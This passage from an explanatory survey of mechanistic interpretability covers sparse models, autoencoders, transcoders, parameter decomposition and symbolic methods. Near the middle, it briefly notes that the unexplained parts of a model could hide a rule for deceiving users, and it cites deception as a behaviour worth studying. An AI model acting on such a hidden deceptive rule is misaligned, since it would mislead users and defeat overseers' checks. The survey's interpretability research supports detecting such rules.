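| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. Under the stricter test, the sparse model had about six times the other's share of interpretable weights. Even so, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed that test. Some may have failed because the rules could describe only nearby tokens, not meanings or long-range patterns such as being inside an open string. The percentages varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the language model used, but the four models ranked in the same order.

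A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the computation, though it can still add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Because dense models take much less compute to run, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, small modules that convert activations between the two models before each attention or neuron block. One part of each bridge turns dense activations into sparse ones, and the other does the reverse.

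Training rewards accurate translation. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but the team used only mixtures with a single switch.

The evidence so far is two examples with small four-layer models. In the first, the researchers changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

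Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they chose the channels by hand. The results show that some concepts translate between the models, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. To save compute, they suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Later methods avoid much of the computation by starting from a trained model or by making something other than the weights sparse. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the 48 attention and neuron matrices in a trained GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse matrices, then fine-tuned the nonzero weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27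 million.

Yan and colleagues' method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training, but the smaller figure excludes the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. The converted model is also only about 68 percent sparse. It did about as well as the sparse-trained model on two circuit tests and better on two others. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in a 27-billion-parameter model but have not converted a whole model of that size.

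*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) removes connections between tokens rather than removing weights. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, keeping only 0.44 percent of the attention connections raised the loss from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in the sparse models had up to 100 times fewer edges between components. This method has worked on a much larger model than weight-sparse training has, but it leaves the weights dense, so individual neurons can be as hard to interpret as before.

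Korznikov and colleagues limit how many neurons can be active at once. Their model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model. When a language model described the neurons, its descriptions were 87 percent accurate at predicting when they would be active, compared with 61 percent for the dense model and 50 percent for guessing. The model has only five layers and generates children's stories, so it is unclear whether the same tradeoff would hold in a large model.

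Sparse activations are also easier to speed up on existing chips. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that, with specialised code for sparse activations, a model with 2 billion parameters trained about 22 percent more efficiently and ran about 21 percent faster. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that when training text is limited, sparse models can match the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. Neither result establishes that people can understand the models.

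## How much of a trained model's performance do mechanistic explanations capture?

Researchers can keep using a dense model instead of training a sparse one, replace some parts of a copy with more interpretable approximations, and measure how much worse the copy predicts. They cannot work out the size of the copy's extra error from the theoretical limit on simpler explanations.

Few projects have reported that error on a strict scale. In the two projects described here, copies of the original model that used only a few interpretable parts at a time performed about as well as a model with a tenth of the original's training.

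### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites another model's hidden state as a sum of a few active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this version:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Here *x* is the hidden state and *b* is a learned offset. The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *W*<sub>dec</sub> holds one direction per feature, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a sum of *k* directions, each multiplied by its score. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*.

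Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1), the offset is zero, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 2, 1 and 2.2. With *k* = 1, only the third feature is kept, because it has the highest score, and the reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). The later layers of the copy receive this instead of (2, 1), which can change the copy's predictions.

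An SAE describes what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation done by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons found in each layer of a transformer. It learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a larger set of features of which few are active at once. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

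A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the hidden state at layer *ℓ*, *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* holds the activations of that layer's features, and *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any score below a threshold to zero. An ordinary transcoder keeps only the term in which *ℓ′* equals *ℓ*. Training minimises the squared error in the outputs plus a penalty on active features.

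A replacement model is a copy of the network that runs on such approximations. Testing the copy's predictions matters because a low reconstruction error proves little by itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign one to every possible hidden state. It would then reconstruct each state perfectly with a single active feature but reveal no structure.

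### From loss to compute

Many papers report the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_m}$$

*L<sub>m</sub>* is the original model's cross-entropy loss, *L<sub>r</sub>* is the copy's loss, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss after setting the hidden state to zero. Zeroing the hidden state makes *L*<sub>0</sub> very high, so even a poor copy recovers most of the difference between *L*<sub>0</sub> and *L<sub>m</sub>*. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the copy by how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent on loss recovered, but the copy's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

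Loss recovered can be calculated for a small language model from the interpretability company Goodfire. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.71 for the 67-million-parameter model and 3.02 for one of its interpretable versions. Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of ln(50,277), or about 10.83. With that as a stand-in for *L*<sub>0</sub>, the loss recovered is (10.83 − 3.02)/(10.83 − 2.71), or 96 percent.

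The original model had reached 3.02 after 8,000 of its 100,000 training steps, so the pretraining compute recovered is 8.0 percent. Each step used 1,024 passages of 512 tokens, so the interpretable version predicts about as well as the original did after 4.2 billion of its 52 billion tokens.

The two percentages differ so much because loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly afterwards. This model's loss fell to 2.94 in the first 11.8 percent of training and by only another 0.23 over the rest.

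Compute recovered is a stricter measure, but it is imperfect. Models with equal loss can have different abilities, and a damaged copy may keep a skill the original learned late while losing one it learned early. The result also depends on the reference curve. The learning rate for Goodfire's model was still high at step 8,000, and a training run planned to end there would probably have reached a lower loss, so the 8.0 percent figure may slightly overstate the compute recovered.

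### Replacing one layer, then every layer

The 2024 GPT-4 autoencoder had 16 million features and replaced the hidden state at a single point, five-sixths of the way through the network. In its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that many features were still hard to interpret and that fully mapping a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

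A year later, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs throughout an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features. They tested the copy only on prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, and its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of them. Excluding the easy cases probably lowered this match rate, though excluding the original's mistakes may have raised it. The copy kept the original's attention layers, so replacing the MLPs alone changed about half of the predictions. The match rate cannot be converted into an equivalent amount of compute because it does not measure loss.

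Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent with 235 features active per token, compared with 11.5 percent with 88 features active for the small model.

Errors grow as each approximate layer passes its output to the next. To study a particular prompt, the Anthropic team therefore builds a *local* replacement model, which adds the missing error back at every layer and keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed. Its output matches the original's exactly, but only because it includes correction terms that nobody can interpret. Similarly, Steerling's split of a token's score is exact because it includes a residual.

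The team tested faithfulness by making the same small change in the local copy and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and larger transcoders did slightly worse.

Cross-layer features can make a computation look simpler than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while a cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model uses that loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful to the model's computation.

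### Splitting up the weights themselves

SAEs and transcoders approximate a model with new functions of a different form. Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into parts. Goodfire's method, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. A subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output.
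2. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance for each token, from 0 to 1.
3. The method weakens the unimportant subcomponents by varying amounts and runs the model.
4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original's with as few important subcomponents as possible.

In the third step, the matrix becomes

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

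where *V<sub>c</sub>* is the direction that subcomponent *c* reads, *U<sub>c</sub>* is the direction it writes, *g<sub>c</sub>* is its importance and *r<sub>c</sub>* is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays at full strength. One with importance 0 can have any strength, and one with importance 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1.

Training uses both random values of *r<sub>c</sub>* and values found by an optimiser, the adversary, which searches for those that change the output most. Further penalties keep the remainder small and discourage subcomponents from being important too often, because a subcomponent that is important very often may serve two unrelated functions.

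The method requires that the unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination, not only all at once. If one subcomponent raises a token's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction, so both should count as important. This stricter rule also excludes useless explanations that have a separate subcomponent for every training example. Such a lookup table would reproduce each output when only the matching entry was on, but other entries would interfere if they were on too.

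The method split the 24 weight matrices of Goodfire's four-layer model into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 important at each token. One responds to the word "it", for example, and another to opening angle brackets. The method also covers attention, which transcoders do not, and the researchers found that the subcomponents for attending to the previous token were spread over several attention heads. When they varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders used nearly every available feature, which suggests that their features depend more on how many are available.

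### Why one decomposition recovers both 82 and 8 percent

Bushnaq and colleagues measured performance with different choices of subcomponents, leaving out the remainder each time:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
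| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4 percent figure shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, but keeping all of them on for every token does not simplify the model. When strengths are random, a subcomponent with zero importance still runs at half strength on average, so subcomponents rated unimportant can still contribute. Training also rewards good performance with random strengths.

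Keeping only subcomponents with importance above 0, about 205 per token, is closest to what a person would read as the explanation, and it recovers 11.8 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.1 barely changes the result, so the subcomponents with the lowest importance contribute little. A threshold of 0.5 removes some that matter. Setting each subcomponent's strength equal to its importance weakens subcomponents that the original model uses at full strength.

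Training did not directly reward any of the last four modes. Bushnaq and colleagues write that including the importance-based modes in training would easily have given almost perfect scores, without showing that the decomposition captured more of the model. A low score can therefore be more informative than a high one if training targeted only the test with the high score.

An easy test can make an essential layer look unnecessary. After the text "< u , v", the original model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 55 percent. Removing one attention layer's output lowered this to 1.5 percent, so that layer is essential. The researchers then removed the same layer's output from a circuit they had extracted for this prediction. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the circuit still predicted the bracket with almost 100 percent probability. When the adversary chose the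 strengths, the probability fell to 2.1 percent, close to the original model's 1.5 percent.

The decomposition as a whole is fragile by the adversarial standard, however. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, to measure how far its predictions moved from the original model's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160. Uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give at most 10.8, so the adversary can make the predictions worse than uniform guessing while changing only subcomponents that the method rates as less than fully important.

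Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 1,000 inactive subcomponents each shift a score by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. The shifts cancel out, but an adversary that removes only the subcomponents that lower the score raises it by 5. Goodfire's researchers limit such selective removal in their tests by making the adversary use the same choices for many passages at once. They do not know how much robustness a good explanation needs.

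The network that estimates importance is itself a black box. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. A person can inspect the 205 subcomponents it selects but can't easily see why it selected them.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8 to 27 percent for a whole model favourably with the 10 percent for a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 is vastly larger and the two teams converted loss to compute differently. Goodfire's model was also trained on almost 800 tokens per parameter, so its loss was falling very slowly by the end of training, and raising the loss by only 0.01 corresponds to 18 percent less compute.

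### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Researchers developed transcoders because they considered neurons too tangled to use as units of explanation. In the Anthropic comparison, transcoders did better on every measure than switching off weakly active neurons. But Arora and colleagues found that circuits can be sparse in the neurons themselves, which raised the question of what transcoders add.

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically between 32 and 128 per token, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. On its own, this worked badly. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output:

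$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

where *y* is the output of the pruned MLP. With this correction, the copies' predictions were closer to the original's than those of copies built with transcoders. Yet the pruned neurons reproduced the MLP's actual output less accurately. Adding more correction terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. Part of what transcoders learn to reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on what the model predicts.

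The comparison may favour the neurons, because the linear map was trained to match the original's predictions, while transcoders usually learn only to match MLP outputs. Goodfire's results suggest that this difference matters, since its decomposition clearly beat transcoders trained the usual way but had no clear lead when the training objectives matched. The linear map also mixes the outputs of all the active neurons, so a neuron's effect in the copy is not quite its effect in the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski report KL divergence but not compute recovered, so the pruned neurons cannot be compared with Goodfire's model on that measure.

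They also found that many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. Two-thirds of the way through the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, these near-copies made up 8.9 percent of one transcoder's features but 63.8 percent of its activations. These near-copies were rare in early layers.

The near-copies of neurons were also the more reliable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with a million features twice, from different random starting points, and only about 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to 20,480, the number of features the layer's neurons provide if each sign counts separately, and nearly half of the shared features were near-copies. They also compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in the input. The full transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP.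 The near-copies alone matched that, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

A transcoder feature can therefore have a clear meaning to a reader without corresponding to a stable part of the original computation. But neurons miss some concepts that transcoders find. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the pair, then looked at the text that activated each most. The text contained the pair 75.6 percent of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when highly active, but harder at lower activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the original model uses the extra concepts.

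### Are partial explanations useful?

An explanation that captures a tenth of a model's compute may still be correct about one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks. A pragmatic researcher judges an explanation by whether it helps with the task.

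Interventions on the original model provide the best evidence for this view. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Anthropic's 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph built from transcoder features shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting its own initial. Across such graphs, the strength of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small group of neuron-like features accounted for much of a Llama model's ability to add. Removing these features' contribution cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

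Goodfire's researchers also used their decomposition to edit a model by hand, changing what a single subcomponent writes so that the model tends to complete emoticons as a surprised face. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. With ten examples, it disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but unrelated text more. The researchers say they chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so most edits would probably be harder. Shabalin and Piotrowski also cite earlier work in which SAEs did no better than ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks.

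A mechanistic explanation can also omit the most important step in a computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In another test, the model refused a request for malware whose letters had been scrambled. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were uninterpretable error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had detected the request. Safety teams most need explanations for unusual inputs like this, but such inputs have little effect on average loss.

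A partial explanation is therefore better at showing that a mechanism exists than at ruling one out. If switching off a feature stops a behaviour, the feature contributed to it, even if most of the model remains unexplained. But the unexplained part could still contain a hidden rule for deceiving users, which is one reason some researchers try to turn explanations into proofs.

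## Can symbolic methods match neural networks on accuracy?

A symbolic model computes its predictions with explicit rules, formulas or programs, so people can read the steps instead of reconstructing them from weights. Symbolic models can match or beat ordinary neural networks when people already know the rule that links the inputs to the answer, or when a short formula describes the data. In other cases, symbolic models that are as accurate as neural networks are often far too long to read, or depend on a neural network to recognise the inputs.

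Researchers have tried three main designs. Some attach explicit logic to a network that recognises images. Others search for a formula or program that fits the data. A third group builds networks that people can rewrite as symbols after training.

### Adding handwritten digits

DeepProbLog is a programming language that combines neural networks with logical rules. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) tested it on pairs of handwritten digits. The training data gave the sum of each pair but not the individual digits. A neural network estimated the probability that each image showed each digit from 0 to 9, and a rule written by the researchers stated that the answer is the sum of the two digits.

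Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The digits can add up to 1 in two ways, so

$$P(\text{sum}=1) = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

The program calculates the probability of each answer by adding up the probabilities of all the digit combinations that the rule allows for it. An answer that contradicts the rule gets a probability of zero.

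The same calculation also shows how to improve the network. If the true sum is 1, raising the 0.8 by 0.01 raises the probability of the right answer by 0.006, while raising the 0.1 by 0.01 raises it by only 0.002. Training therefore adjusts the network more strongly towards reading the first image as a 0 than as a 1. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise digits without anyone having labelled them.

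Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly from the images:

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit sums | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit sums | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |

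The ordinary network had to learn the sum for each of 100 possible pairs of digits, while DeepProbLog only had to recognise ten digits. DeepProbLog could also reuse its digit network, trained only on one-digit sums, to get 93.4 percent of two-digit sums right. When 60 percent of the training sums were replaced with random numbers, DeepProbLog was still right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for the ordinary network.

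DeepProbLog made these gains because it was given the definition of addition, which the ordinary network had to learn from examples. The rule excludes a huge number of wrong functions and keeps the right one, so it reduces estimation error without adding approximation error. A wrong or incomplete rule would not have this advantage.

The logic also takes extra computation, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of things to recognise. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all by first compiling the rule into a more compact form, which it can store and reuse. In a simplified poker game with four card images, compiling took 1.3 seconds per example on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for running the networks and the compiled rule.

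### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network trained only on answers may not learn what the rule's symbols are supposed to mean. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system follows its rules and predicts accurately but gets the concepts wrong. Concept leakage is a different fault, in which a concept's score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes.

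Suppose the training set contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads every digit correctly gets both sums right. So does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The training loss is therefore the same for both networks.

In a more dangerous example from Marconato and colleagues, a self-driving car must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. But if engineers reuse the network with a rule that lets the car pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is present, the car may drive at a pedestrian. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules, which are changes to the concepts that don't affect the answers.

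The way the network reads its inputs can remove some of these symmetries. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) tested DeepProbLog and two other neuro-symbolic systems on digit addition, with every possible pair in the training data. Among the models that mastered the task, between 83 and 100 percent learned a shortcut when the network read both images together, but none did when the same network read each image separately. Two zeros are the only pair that adds up to 0, so a network that reads images one at a time must recognise zeros. It must then recognise ones to get 0 + 1 right, and so on up to 9.

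This protection failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Models could then swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. The study measured accuracy by F1 score, out of 100. Two of the three systems scored above 98 on the sums and DeepProbLog scored 85, but all three scored below 1 on the digits.

Labelling some of the digits was not enough by itself, as the best of the three systems still scored only 21.5 on digits. Adding a penalty that encouraged the network to use all ten digits raised the scores to 88 for DeepProbLog and 99 for another system, but only to 42 for the third. In a separate test, all three systems scored about 0 on digits when trained on sums alone, and at least 98 when trained on sums and products together. The sum and product of two numbers together determine the numbers, so training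 on both leaves much less room for a shortcut.

Shortcuts also occur with real images. On a dataset of driving scenes, DeepProbLog had to recognise 21 concepts and predict which of four actions were allowed. It scored 71.4 on actions but 39.4 on concepts. Training on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score by about three points, to 68.2. Poor labels for the concepts behind left turns may account for some of that drop.

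A concept model with additional unnamed concepts scored about the same on actions (70.8) and higher on concepts (62.1). But it chose actions with a learned linear layer, so it could not guarantee that they obeyed the traffic rules. DeepProbLog's guarantee also has a weakness, because it applies to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian, even if the classification is wrong.

A few labels can sometimes solve the problem. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image per digit is enough to distinguish right readings from wrong ones. Driving systems would probably need more labels, because pedestrians vary much more in appearance than handwritten digits.

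### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, without fixing its form in advance. Most programs start with random formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. They keep the better ones, change or combine parts of them, adjust the constants and repeat. Finding the best formula is NP-hard, so these programs usually cannot guarantee finding it.

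A longer formula can fit the data more closely, but it is harder to read and more likely to fit noise. Researchers therefore look at the Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no other formula is both shorter and more accurate. They usually measure length in nodes, counting each operation, variable and constant, so 0.09 + *D* has three nodes.

*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 symbolic regression methods on 24 datasets, running each method 30 times per dataset. No method was best on every dataset. Most of the top methods fine-tuned the constants in each formula as well as its structure.

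Half the datasets came from physics and astronomy, where most of the accepted equations are known. Only one method recovered one of these equations, Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain stars to how quickly they pulsate. On almost every problem, the other methods found formulas either longer and more accurate than the accepted one or shorter and less accurate. Even the true equation does not fit noisy data perfectly, so a longer formula that fits better may be describing the noise.

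The results for Kepler's third law show that a short and accurate formula can still be wrong. Kepler found that a planet's orbital period grows as its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5. For his data on six planets, the formula closest to the law in length and accuracy was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78$$

where *a* is the distance and both quantities are on a standardised scale. Its fit was almost perfect, with an *R*² of 1.00 after rounding (*R*² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for). But the tanh function levels off, so the formula implies that all very distant planets have nearly the same orbital period. People can see this fault by reading the formula.

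### Formulas as accurate as boosted trees

Symbolic regression can match the accuracy of strong black-box models on tabular data. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo, 2026) presents a method that builds a model in rounds. Each round generates a batch of random formulas, uses linear regression to find the weighted sum that best fits the current errors, and adds a fraction of that sum to the model. On a benchmark of 122 regression problems, the method ranked third for accuracy, with no significant difference from the boosted-tree methods XGBoost and LightGBM. It ranked first on the 60 problems with real data. Another symbolic method, Operon, was more accurate overall but much slower.

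The synthetic half of the benchmark may favour formulas. Aldeia and colleagues note that about half of its problems were variations on one family of artificial datasets, and that this biased earlier results. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* left out synthetic data for a similar reason, and symbolic regression was still among the best interpretable methods for predicting numbers. The synthetic problems also cannot explain Ortega and colleagues' first place on real data.

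However, the formulas are too long for anyone to follow from start to finish, and Ortega and colleagues call size the method's clearest limitation. In separate tests on six datasets, the version they chose for the benchmarks had a median of 53,600 nodes and an *R*² of 0.970, while the shortest version had 12,500 nodes and an *R*² of 0.941. On the main benchmark, the models did not differ significantly in size from XGBoost's.

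The method did less well at classification. Compared with 31 other methods, it ranked 11th on 120 two-class problems and 13th on 80 problems with more classes. On the two-class problems, it ranked behind XGBoost and LightGBM but ahead of ResNet, a neural network.

### Language models that write formulas and rules

A language model can propose formulas using what it learned from text, instead of starting from random ones. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains language models for symbolic regression. On a benchmark of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, its formulas had an average *R*² of 0.957, and 64.7 percent of them matched the correct equation exactly. These equations are in many textbooks, so the result may partly reflect equations the model had already seen in training. That makes it weaker evidence of how well the method works on data with no known equation.

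Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, use a language model to write short sets of rules. Their program, CLIPPER, shows the model up to 100 training examples and asks for one rule, written as a small piece of code. It then tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight of

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

where *p* is the total weight of the positive examples that the rule covers and *q* is that of the negative ones (a tiny constant added to each prevents division by zero).

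For example, suppose a rule for predicting default covers defaulters with a total weight of 0.20 and borrowers who repaid with a total weight of 0.05. The rule itself gets a weight of ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. CLIPPER then halves the weight of the covered defaulters and doubles the weight of the covered borrowers who repaid, so each group has a total weight of 0.10. The rule no longer separates the two groups, and the language model has to find a different pattern for the next rule. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply to a case and does not use the language model.

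Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, an older program that uses the same procedure but finds each rule by a conventional search. With 1,200 training examples and samples of the same size, CLIPPER's average error on seven tabular datasets was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for SLIPPER. CLIPPER also had a lower error than a version of SLIPPER that searches all the training data at once, but only with up to about 500 training examples. With more, CLIPPER needed extra statistics from the full data to stay ahead, and with 2,000 its error was slightly higher even with those statistics. The typical rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the settings.

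On text, CLIPPER beat other rule learners by wide margins, partly because a language model can write search patterns that are hard for a conventional program to find. One such pattern finds a high creatinine value in a patient's notes. CLIPPER was compared only with other interpretable methods, so these results do not show how far it is behind a neural network.

Poesia and Sampaio (2025) compared their method with neural networks in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*. A decision tree predicts poorly from the raw contents of 64 chess squares, because one square reveals very little about who is winning. It does much better with a feature such as the difference in value between the two sides' pieces. Poesia and Sampaio had language models write code for such features and combined them in decision trees. One version of the method finds the branch with the most errors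 and prompts a language model for features that would help with the cases in that branch.

They report that the resulting models were often competitive with neural networks at evaluating chess positions, classifying small images and detecting text written by AI. This extends symbolic methods to raw images and text without a neural network at prediction time. But a single chess model could use up to 50,000 lines of code. A person can read and test any one feature more easily than a neuron, but checking how hundreds of features work together would require a large software audit.

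### Networks that convert into symbols

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network with a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight. The units simply add up what they receive. For *n* inputs, the basic form is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{2n+1} G_j\big(g_{j,1}(x_1) + g_{j,2}(x_2) + \dots + g_{j,n}(x_n)\big)$$

where each *g* and *G* is a curve that people can plot. The inner sums resemble a GAM, but the outer curves also allow interactions. For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers using only sums and curves:

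$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2)$$

With 3 and 4, this gives 24.5 − 12.5 = 12. If training produces curves like these, a person can recognise the squares and write down the formula. Gao and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes prune a trained KAN and use symbolic regression to turn it into a short expression.

A theorem guarantees that suitable curves exist for any continuous function on a bounded range, but not that they are smooth enough to learn or simple enough to recognise. KANs also need more parameters. If each curve takes ten numbers to describe, a KAN has ten times as many parameters as an ordinary network with the same connections. A 2025 study by Hou and others, cited by Gao and colleagues, found that KANs often take much more computation, train less reliably and perform worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grows. KANs therefore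 look more useful for small scientific problems than as a replacement for large networks.

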